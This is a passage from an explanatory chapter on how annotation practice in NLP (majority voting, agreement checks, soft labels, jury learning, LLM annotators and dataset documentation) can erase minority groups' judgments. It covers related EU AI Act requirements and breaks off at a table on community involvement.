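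Annotators also have reasons to hide what they think. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It reports that workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own view and guess what the client wants. In many newer projects, workers check labels suggested by a machine, and they are more likely to accept a plausible one than to do the extra work of disagreeing.

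A scale with more options captures more, but researchers often reduce it to yes or no afterwards. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the ratings of a Reddit comment that swears and criticises male politicians for restricting what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Two men chose the second point and two the third. Two women chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. The averages are identical, but the yes-or-no result depends on where "offensive" begins:

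| "Offensive" begins at | Men who count as offended | Women who count as offended |
|---|---|---|
| Second point | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Third point | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Fourth point | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Men look more easily offended than women with the first cut-off and less easily offended with the last. Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general. But a researcher who published only the yes-or-no labels, or only the average, would hide how strongly the women disagreed with one another.

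### How agreement checks remove careful people

Many projects keep testing annotators after hiring them, by comparing their answers with the researchers' or the majority's. In a hypothetical test of 100 posts, the researchers consider ten offensive. One worker marks those ten as offensive, along with 15 others containing coded insults that the researchers didn't recognise. A second worker clicks "not offensive" every time without reading. The first agrees with the researchers on 85 posts and the second on 90, so a pass mark of 90% would remove only the worker who recognised the coded insults.

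Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The first worker marks 25% of the posts and the researchers mark 10%, so chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.70. The first worker's kappa is 0.5, while the worker who never marks anything gets 0.

However, a consistent difference and carelessness can produce the same kappa. A third worker who marks the researchers' ten posts and 15 others chosen at random also scores 0.5. To tell this worker from the first, researchers would have to show both the same posts again or ask for their reasons.

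Other methods keep every annotator but give some more weight than others. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes several, the oldest from 1979. A program estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, adjusting both until they fit the data. These methods assume that every item has one correct label. If most annotators miss the coded insults, the program estimates a high false-alarm rate for the worker who notices them and gives that worker's "offensive" votes less weight.

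Munir and colleagues call this way of thinking the "noisy sensor" fallacy because it treats people as faulty instruments that all measure the same thing. A team can raise its agreement score by dropping the annotators who differ from the rest or the labels people disagree about. If reviewers and clients take high agreement as proof of quality, they reward teams for removing disagreement in this way.

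### The arithmetic of majority voting

Majority voting can erase a group's judgment even when every annotator is honest and passes every check. Suppose that 13% of the annotator pool belongs to a group whose members all find a certain post offensive, and that nobody else does. Five people drawn at random label it. The recorded label is "offensive" only if at least three of them belong to the group. With p as the group's share of the pool, the probability is

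10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a group makes up 13% of annotators and five annotators are chosen at random for each post, the group has a majority on about 1.8% of posts. With three annotators per post, the figure is about 4.6%. With five, at least one member of the group labels about half of the posts, so the group's objection is often in the raw data, but the majority vote nearly always removes it when the other annotators don't share it.

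If the researchers recruit more widely and the group makes up 40% of the pool, five annotators will record the label "offensive" about 32% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the group is still outvoted about two times in three. Hiring 25 annotators per post lowers the figure to about 15%, because a larger sample reflects the pool's majority more reliably.

Diversifying the pool of annotators won't make a group's view the usual result if the group is still less than half the pool and everyone else disagrees with it. Researchers can instead assign posts about a group to annotators from that group, or change the rule for combining votes. The table shows three rules for five annotators. The last column assumes that nobody finds the post offensive and that each annotator clicks the wrong answer 5% of the time.

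| "Offensive" votes needed | Recorded as offensive, group is 13% of pool | Recorded as offensive, group is 40% of pool | Harmless post recorded as offensive by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.8% | 32% | 0.1% |
| Two | 13% | 66% | 2.3% |
| One | 50% | 92% | 23% |

Requiring fewer votes to mark a post as offensive protects the minority's judgment but lets more mistakes through. It also helps only people who want the post marked. Speakers of African American English who consider a phrase harmless would do worse under a one-vote rule, because a single outsider could have it labelled offensive.

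Real groups are rarely unanimous. If 80% of the group and 10% of everyone else found the post offensive, a majority vote of five annotators would label it offensive about 5% of the time when the group made up 13% of the annotator pool, and about 28% of the time when it made up 40%.

### Whose answers differ most from the recorded label

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels represent the annotators who produced them. For three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they calculated the agreement (kappa) between each annotator's answers and the majority labels for the same items.

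For joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In the sentiment dataset, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators, or about a third, also had very low agreement with the majority label.

Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. The sentiment annotators also gave only about 40 answers each, so chance alone would produce some low scores. But each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label, which raises everyone's apparent agreement with it.

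Only the sentiment dataset recorded annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, while Black annotators had 0.37. Women did not differ significantly from men, nor did conservatives from liberals or moderates. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The published test implies 2,390 observations, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators, so the reported significance level (p = 0.03) is doubtful.

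Prabhakaran and colleagues left any group with fewer than 50 annotators out of this analysis, which excluded the two Middle Eastern annotators, the four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, and the only non-binary annotator.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that consensus typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. The sentiment data fit the claim about race weakly and do not fit the claim about gender, although all the sentiment annotators were over 50 and other tasks may differ. The review is strongest in explaining how majority votes remove minority judgments, which can happen to any group that is outnumbered in a particular annotator pool.

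### Keeping the answers

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which researchers release labels. Take a post that one of five annotators found offensive:

1. With only the aggregated label, a user sees "not offensive".
2. With the distribution, a user sees that 20% objected, but can't tell whether the same person objects to many similar posts.
3. With each annotator's answers under an anonymous number, a user can see that annotator 17 regularly objects to posts of this kind.
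4. With background information as well, a user can check whether others who share annotator 17's background object too.

Researchers can always calculate a majority label (the first level) from individual answers (the third), but they can't recover the answers from the label. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommend releasing individual answers, leaving users to decide how to combine them, and including annotators' backgrounds where this can be done responsibly. A combination of ethnicity, age and religion may identify someone, particularly in a small group, and labels for hate speech can reveal that person's politics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, lists several datasets at the fourth level, including an Indonesian hate speech dataset that records each annotator's religion, disability and presidential vote.

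The simplest way to use such data is to train a classifier on the distribution of answers, known as a soft label. During training, the program adjusts its predicted shares p to reduce a penalty such as

−Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k. For a given post the penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the real shares. With majority labels, q is always 0 or 1, so a post that 13% of people find offensive looks the same in training as a post that nobody does. With soft labels the classifier can learn the 13%, as the classifier in the Wikipedia project did with its annotators' votes. But if a platform then hides only posts that score above 50%, the minority loses at that stage instead.

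### One output per annotator

A soft label doesn't show who disagreed. Davani and colleagues built a classifier that keeps this information by predicting each annotator's answer separately. A shared language model, BERT, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's answer. BERT learns from all the labels, while each annotator's layer learns only from the posts that person labelled.

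They tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts labelled by 18 people, with about three labels per post. A majority vote of the new classifier's 18 predictions reached an F1 score of 59.5 in predicting the real majority label, against 57.3 for a standard classifier trained directly on majority labels. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the standard classifier. Training 18 separate classifiers took 158 minutes and gave a worse score, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

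In the emotion data, the new classifier did better on two of six emotions. When the researchers removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, but most differences could have been due to chance. The method is meant to preserve individual judgments, but it worked best without the people who had labelled the fewest items. This is a problem if members of a small group tend to label fewer items.

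These scores measure how well the classifier predicts the majority, so they don't show that minorities fare better. The method also records predicted disagreement. On the Gab data, the predictions varied much more on posts where the classifier was wrong about the majority (a variance of 0.170, compared with 0.049 where it was right). A platform could therefore send posts with widely varying predictions to a human moderator. Davani and colleagues warn that a developer could misuse the method by giving less weight to annotators who often disagree with the majority in order to get a better score. This would exclude those annotators more thoroughly than an ordinary vote.

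Giving each annotator a separate layer in the model becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes clustering annotators who tend to agree and giving each cluster one output. This did better than both majority labels and individual outputs, and took less computation than individual outputs. Clustering could still hide the judgments of a very small group if the program places its members in the nearest large cluster.

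### Jury learning

A classifier with many outputs still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user of the classifier choose whose judgments count. Their system works in four steps:

1. The user fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example four Black women, four white men and four people of any background.
2. The system picks annotators from the dataset who match the descriptions.
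3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to. It then averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries that fit the same description and reports the median result, so that a few unusual jurors don't decide the outcome.

The dataset had 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five of 17,280 annotators. A standard classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, and the jury system's predictions differed by 0.61. For Black annotators the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and for Asian annotators from 0.83 to 0.62. A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual rating habits had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits the earlier finding that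 a person's past labels predict their ratings better than their demographics do.

Averaging ratings gives a minority more influence than counting votes does. Suppose a jury of 12 rates a comment, which counts as toxic if the average is above 1. If jurors from one group rate it 3 and all others rate it 0.5, the average is 0.92 with two jurors from the group and 1.13 with three, so three are enough to change the outcome. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse the jury's decision. Users can make the jury depend on the subject, for example by adding women when a comment mentions #MeToo.

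Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. Sixteen moderators produced usable juries, in which the share of non-white people was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's, mostly on comments that the annotators had disagreed about more.

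Munir and colleagues cite this figure as the effect of changing who sits on the jury. But Gordon and colleagues compared two different programs, so some decisions might have changed even if the jury had matched the original annotators. They also didn't check whether the groups on the juries agreed with the results.

The jurors are predictions, and nobody consults the people behind them. The system can't seat anyone from a group that the dataset lacks. A user can fill a jury with racists, and the classifier will then make racist decisions. Gordon and colleagues also worry that companies may blame a jury for decisions the companies are still responsible for.

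### How well systems predict individual answers

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition that tested many such methods on the same data. Fifteen teams took part. Systems predicted the distribution of answers to each item in one task and each annotator's answer in the other. The table shows the average error in the second task, where 0 is perfect. The simple method always predicts the most frequent answer in the training data.

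| What annotators judged | Number of annotators | Simple method | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| How sarcastic a reply is | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

On the irony dataset, the best system got about 29% of individual answers wrong, compared with about 32% for the simple method. No other system did significantly better than the simple method. Systems did much better on the last two datasets, where the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers in writing. A moderation dataset labelled by hundreds of crowdworkers is more like the irony dataset.

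Predicting how annotators split on irony was somewhat easier. The best system's estimate of the share who saw irony was off by an average of about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the simple method.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in its prompt, then asked it to label a new item as that person would. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which used a similar method with ten examples per annotator. Earlier answers greatly improved Opt-ICL's predictions, but demographic details made almost no difference. Knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity did help one team that used a smaller model.

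Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show how well any system would predict the judgment of someone new, such as a member of a community that had no annotators.

### Language models in place of annotators

Developers increasingly ask language models to label data, because they are cheaper and faster than people. Some developers try to restore the missing variety by telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, identity groups, give two reasons to expect problems:

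- Online text rarely states who wrote it. The words "a blind person" appear in text about blind people, often by sighted authors, so a model may learn how outsiders imagine the group.
- Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words. When it answers repeatedly as members of a group, it tends to give the typical answer each time and leaves out the disagreement within the group.

One study compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from four 2023 language models, covering 16 identities. On questions about life in America and politics, when the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of those groups more than what members wrote themselves. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border.

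The models' answers were also less varied than people's on every question. In 100 answers to a question with five possible positions, the two GPT models typically covered only three. Raising the randomness setting made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Using a name typical of a group instead of naming the group made answers for Black men and women more realistic, but didn't fully solve the problem.

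When the models judged whether a message was toxic, however, their answers were no closer to outsiders' than to insiders'. Wang and colleagues accept that models may suit some labelling that would otherwise cost too much.

Tests with newer models also found problems in labelling. Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 openly available models to rate texts on a five-point scale for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five answers with the share of each annotator group that chose each answer. They measured the difference as the amount of probability that has to move to make the two match, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. They then divided this by four, the largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

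When the prompt didn't specify an identity, the models' answers generally matched those of white, college-educated annotators best. For models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the average score was 0.047 higher for white annotators than for Black annotators. This gap is like moving 19% of the models' probability one step further from the Black annotators' answers.

Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator made their ratings match Black annotators' ratings less closely, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators did rate texts as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by more, 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched people better in general but responded no better to the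 identity instructions.

The tests covered only English. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results may not hold for the biggest commercial systems. Each text had about six ratings, so often only one or two people from a group rated a given text. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their comparisons in other ways and found the same overall pattern.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue for using models. They asked a model to estimate what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than to answer as a woman, and checked the estimate against the answers of at least 50 women. They did the same for men and non-binary people, using 120 comments in all. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women.

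A model can estimate a group's judgments as accurately as a few of its members can, because such small samples are imprecise. Suppose 30% of women would call a comment toxic. A sample of five women will typically miss that figure by about 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 5), so a model that is usually within 20 points is about as accurate. A sample of fifty women would typically miss by only 6.5 points.

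The two 2026 studies measured different things, and a model may estimate a group's average fairly well but still fail to reproduce the range of opinion within it. Amin and colleagues' comparison with people also covered only gender, not race. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models had almost no default preference on gender, while the gaps were largest on race. Amin and colleagues expect that people will still be needed for small or very specific groups, and wherever taking part matters in itself. A developer with three annotators per comment might reasonably add a model's estimate, but would need members of the group to find out whether that estimate can be trusted.

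### Errors, right answers and decisions

Some disagreement is error, and majority voting is good at removing it. If a question has a right answer and each annotator has an 80% chance of giving it, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. For a task such as marking which words in a text are place names, keeping the minority answers would mostly preserve mistakes. Majority voting fails on questions where informed people disagree.

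Researchers can sometimes separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. For VariErr, the dataset behind the sentence task in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label, including their own, made sense given its explanation. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who chose it later rejects it, while a label that the others accept is a legitimate reading they may not have considered. This required 7,732 extra judgments, so it suits a small set of disputed items better than a whole corpus.

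Annotators can also discuss their disagreements instead of voting. Munir and colleagues cite research on social media posts from a conflict zone, where experts disagreed on up to 71% of hate speech labels before discussing them. Discussion can bring out local knowledge that a vote would discard, but confident annotators may also talk others out of correct judgments.

Even a platform that knows exactly who thinks what about a comment must either show it or hide it. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree this much, so its makers have to choose whose judgment prevails. They can choose differently for different purposes. A platform could attach a warning when a sizeable minority objects, and remove a comment only when most people object or when the group it targets does. If it hid every comment that 13% of people found offensive, it would remove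 many that the other 87% thought harmless, including some written by members of other minorities. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries, so that people affected by the decisions can see whose judgment was used and object to it.

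## Documenting who is in a dataset and who is missing

Anyone who reuses a dataset needs to know who wrote the texts, who labelled them and whom the makers left out. Documentation is a structured written record of these facts, and researchers have proposed several standard formats for it since 2018. Dataset makers complete some alongside the data and write others before any data exists.

### The main forms

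Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the data statement in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. In a data statement, a dataset's makers explain why they chose the texts and name the language variety more exactly than "English" or "Arabic". They record when and where people wrote or spoke, for what audience and on what topics. They also describe the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class of the people who produced the texts. They describe the annotators separately, which is useful because one group may write the posts and another judge them, as with African American English.

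In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed datasheets that suit any kind of data. They are named after the sheets that list an electronic component's characteristics and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers record who paid for it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the material, which uses they advise against and who will maintain it. They also state whether the data is a sample of something larger, and whether the people in it knew about or agreed to its collection.

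*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a form for documenting how a dataset was annotated. Its 25 questions range from how developers worded the task to whether annotators can later withdraw their answers. Developers must state what a table of annotators' ages and genders would not show: which perspectives they favoured, which they considered harmful and screened out, and whether the annotator pool includes the communities that the finished system may affect.

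As an example, Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary project that rates 20,000 English tweets for toxicity. The developers favour raters who have experienced online harassment, balance the pool roughly by gender and reserve at least 10% of places for people over 65. They reject anyone who doesn't mark several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. Because these choices are in writing, a reader can dispute them, for instance by asking whether the test tweets excluded people with a different idea of toxicity. The developers also write that they achieved "decent representation among marginalized groups", which a reader can't judge without the figures.

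An ethics sheet covers a whole task, such as recognising emotions in text, and people can write one before anyone collects data. Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada proposed the format in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) and wrote a full example with 50 considerations, *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021). One consideration is what "recognising emotion" means. If Sara posts a tweet and Li reads it, a system could try to infer what Sara feels, what she wants to convey or what Li thinks she feels. Annotators are in Li's position, so if developers treat their labels as Sara's real feelings, the system will misread people who express emotion in less common ways. Noticing this before data collection lets a team change the task, rather than only add a warning to the finished dataset's documentation.

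*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) recommends that dataset makers write collection policies, as archives and libraries do. Archivists decide what a collection is for and what belongs in it before they accept any material. Makers of language datasets more often take what is easy to get and describe it afterwards. With a policy, a team might commit to collecting at least 1,000 abusive posts about each of religion, caste and gender. If it ended up with only 40 about caste, anyone could see the shortfall. Without a policy, the team could describe the same data as a dataset about religion and gender, and nobody would know that it had failed to cover caste.

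| Form | When people write it | What it can show about exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics sheet | Before a project begins | People whom the usual version of a task leaves out |
| Collection policy | Before collection | Differences between the plan and the finished dataset |
| Data statement | With the dataset | Groups missing among the authors or annotators |
| Datasheet | During and after the work | Material lost through sampling and cleaning |
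| CrowdWorkSheets | During and after annotation | Whose judgment the developers favoured |

### A data statement for an invented dataset

Suppose that a university team in India wants to detect hateful tweets aimed at Indian users. A short data statement for its dataset might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and selection | Training a detector for hate based on religion, gender or ethnicity. 12,000 public tweets that contain at least one of 60 English slurs. |
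| Language variety | Indian English. A language detector removed most posts that mix Hindi and English. |
| Authors | 4,100 users with an Indian location in their profile, at most ten tweets each. Age, gender, religion and caste unknown. |
| Annotators | Nine graduate students aged 22 to 29, six men and three women. Seven Hindus, one Muslim and one Christian. Caste not asked. Two hours of training. |
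| Situation | Public tweets from January to March 2022, collected in June 2022. Mostly replies to strangers. |
| Topics | Politics, religion and cricket. |
| Labels | Three annotators per tweet, majority vote. |

A reader can see several exclusions immediately. The detector will have learned little about posts that mix Hindi and English, which are common in India. The definition of hate leaves out caste, and a search for English slurs will miss most coded insults. All the annotators are young and highly educated.

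Readers can also estimate from the entries that the only Muslim annotator labelled about a third of the tweets, assuming the team assigned them at random. A tweet needed two votes to count as hateful, so when only this annotator recognised an insult to Muslims, the recorded label was "not hateful".

However, the statement can't show how large most of the gaps are. It lists caste as unknown, so Dalits might have written 1% of the tweets or 20%. The collection date shows that moderators had at least two months to remove posts, but not how many they removed. The team would need a random sample to find out how much hate the slur list missed, and it would have to ask older annotators and Muslim annotators to label the tweets to find out whether their labels differed.

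A data statement is also limited by what its writers think to include. This one mentions caste only because its imaginary writers knew it mattered. If they had left it out, many foreign readers wouldn't have noticed. The table above also has no entry on disability, either as a reason for hate or as part of anyone's background.

### Defining and testing a claim of diversity

Makers often describe a dataset as "diverse" without explaining what they mean, a practice Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) object to in *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*. They examined 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose makers presented them as more diverse. The word referred to anything from weather to writing style to annotators' personalities. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. For about three-quarters, the makers did not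 discuss the limitations of their collection method.

Zhao and colleagues want makers to treat diversity as a construct, like hate or toxicity, which they have to define and then measure. For a dataset of "diverse English tweets", this could work as follows:

1. **Define it.** The makers decide that diversity here means a variety of countries, and explain why the task needs it.
2. **Choose an indicator.** They state how they assign each tweet to a country, for example from the user's profile, and how they treat users with no location.
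3. **Check reliability.** They repeat the collection and see whether the mix of countries stays similar. A change doesn't prove that the method is bad, because an election may have altered what people post.
4. **Check validity.** They compare the result with other measures of the same thing, which should agree. They also check that country isn't tied to something unrelated. If all the Nigerian tweets are about football and all the American ones about politics, a classifier may learn the topics instead of the varieties of English.

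Counting countries isn't enough for the second step. Suppose that two datasets each cover ten countries. In one, each country supplies 10% of the tweets. In the other, the United States supplies 91% and the other nine countries 1% each. If pᵢ is the share of tweets from country i, the effective number of countries is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives 10 for the first dataset and about 1.6 for the second. Zhao and colleagues mention a more general measure, the Vendi Score, which also accounts for how similar the items are. It reduces to this formula if tweets from the same country count as identical and tweets from different countries as completely different. Neither measure shows whether the makers chose the right kind of diversity, since a dataset with ten equally represented countries could still contain only men's tweets.

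Makers of 48.5% of the datasets offered a different kind of evidence, which was how well a model performed when trained or tested on the data. But a model can do well for other reasons. In one early dataset of questions about pictures, a program could score well by answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without looking at the picture.

If makers claim that their annotators represent a wide range of views, very high agreement on a controversial subject counts against the claim.

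Even good documentation can leave a claim of diversity partly untested. Segment Anything, which presents a collection of 11 million photographs, includes a datasheet and defines its indicators clearly. It claims geographic diversity, but a program identified each photo's country by looking for place names in the caption, so "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. The instructions given to photographers were not published, so readers can't tell whether the variety of objects in the pictures was planned or came from the size of the collection.

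Zhao and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned diversity or bias, so their percentages don't describe datasets in general. But the makers of the datasets in those papers had the most reason to explain what they meant by diversity.

### How much researchers report about annotators

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often researchers report details about their annotators. It covers 2,667 labelling tasks described in 1,603 papers, published from 2018 to 2025 in the main natural language processing conferences and a leading journal. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details from each paper. On 41 papers checked by hand, the model matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two researchers matched each other. It was right about 97% of the time on whether a paper gave the annotators' age or gender.

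Researchers said where the annotators came from, such as a crowdwork site or a university, for 90.4% of the tasks. They reported annotators' proficiency in the language for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Over the whole period, they reported annotators' ages for about 5% of tasks, their gender for 6% and their country of origin for 2%. The table shows how the percentages changed.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
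|---|---|---|
| Language proficiency | 17.6 | 26.2 |
| Training | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Country of residence | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| Gender | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Age | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| Country of origin | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Political orientation | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Some of the higher figures are less informative than they look. Kunilovskaya and colleagues give a reporting rate of 86.5% for annotators' expertise, but this includes the roughly 40% of tasks that they judged to need no special expertise. Researchers described the annotators' level of expertise for fewer than half of the tasks.

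Papers on hate speech, bias, humour and similar subjects included personal details somewhat more often, but their documentation was not clearly better overall. Documentation was weaker when people rated a model's output than when they labelled data for a new dataset. Many researchers now recommend keeping annotators' disagreements, but only 14 of the 2,667 tasks were recorded as using soft labels to do so.

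These rates may be higher than in the field as a whole. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", and papers that mention annotation there may describe it more fully. When they were compared with a random sample of papers, the rates differed in both directions, mostly by modest amounts, so there is no clear sign of a large bias.

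In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotators and ethical considerations. To test its effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

score = details reported / details that apply to the task

They compared the scores after 2022 with the trend from 2018 to 2021. Scores rose modestly in 2022 and then more slowly than before, so there was no evidence that the checklist substantially improved them right away. This doesn't prove that the checklist had no effect, because the comparison covers only four years on each side and doesn't include a similar field without a checklist. Another large conference had also introduced a checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early.

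The score also counts every detail equally. For a hate speech task, ten general details, such as the number of annotators and their pay, and five details about personal background always apply. If no other details applied, a paper that reported all ten general details but nothing about background would score 0.67, even though readers could not tell whether any annotator belonged to a targeted group.

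### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some documentation compulsory. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include programs that score exams, sort job applications or assess credit. Providers of these systems must use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, check it for harmful biases and gaps, and record where it came from and how they selected and labelled it. Moderating social media isn't on the high-risk list, so these rules don't cover most uses of the hate speech datasets described above.

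The rules on high-risk data do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

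Older systems may be exempt from the rules for longer. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 won't have to comply unless its makers later change its design significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Under a different duty, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 regulation did not postpone it. In the Commission's template, developers list their main data sources, including the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

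Such a summary can show that a model learned mostly from large English-language news sites, but a nurse with a small website in Manila probably couldn't use it to find out whether the model learned from her pages. It also won't show whose pages the filters removed, information that developers now disclose less often than they did around 2020. The Act requires these developers to describe their sources, but it doesn't require their training data to be representative.

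The full records for high-risk systems are meant for the authorities, and the public has no general right to read them. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination laws can request them through the national authority that supervises AI products. An equality body investigating a recruitment program could use them to check which applicants the program's training data covered.

### Privacy, routine answers and the lack of a duty to act

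Díaz and colleagues warn that detailed documentation can expose annotators. In the invented dataset, anyone who knew the nine students could identify the only Muslim among them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want much more reporting, but they also say researchers shouldn't collect sensitive details when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

The team could publish only totals for the whole pool, which would hide who was outvoted, or share individual answers and backgrounds only with researchers who agree to protect them. Recruiting several people from each group would make individuals harder to identify and the labels more informative.

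Privacy law can allow checks for bias. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct harmful biases when this is strictly necessary and anonymised or artificial data would not work. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company can therefore run the check itself, but it cannot publish the sensitive data so that outsiders can repeat the check. Outside the high-risk rules, the regulation permits such checks but does not require them.

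Filling in forms can also become routine. A team can write "annotators came from diverse backgrounds" in every paper and satisfy a reviewer who only checks that there is an answer. Mohammad warns of "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses ethical language to look responsible without changing what it does. The 2022 checklist results are consistent with this worry, but they show only whether details were present, not whether anyone used them.

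Good documentation also takes time that universities and companies seldom reward. Zhao and colleagues found that the dataset was the main contribution in only 40 of the 135 papers they examined. Most of the others also introduced a model or method, which left less space to describe the data. Asking for every possible detail would take up even more time and space. Annotators' political views may affect many labels in a dataset about hate speech against immigrants, but they hardly matter for a dataset of place names. A short record written when the team makes each decision is likely to be more accurate than a long form completed just before publication.

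The most serious objection is that makers can disclose a problem without fixing it, as Dolma's developers did with their toxicity filter. The Indian team could publish its data statement and still release a detector that misses abuse against Dalits. The statement would help only if someone with the power to reject the detector read it and understood the gap.

The rules for high-risk systems go beyond disclosure and set requirements for the data itself. Where these rules don't apply, buyers and platforms can set their own conditions. For example, a platform could refuse to use a hate speech detector in India until its makers had tested it on caste-based abuse and published the results.

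## Giving communities a say, and when being included does harm

Readers can learn from a data statement that a dataset leaves out caste, but by then the people who face caste abuse have usually had no chance to object. Some researchers therefore involve affected people earlier. Others doubt that this always helps, because people can take part in a project without influencing it, and some end up worse off than if nobody had asked them.

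### Four degrees of involvement

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described public participation as a ladder, with manipulation by officials at the bottom and control by citizens at the top. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) suggest a similar ladder for AI, which runs from invisibility, through tokenism, to communities that control their own data. They consider it the bare minimum for people to be present only as data.

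The table applies this idea to a dataset for detecting abuse against Dalits.

| Degree | What Dalit participants do | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
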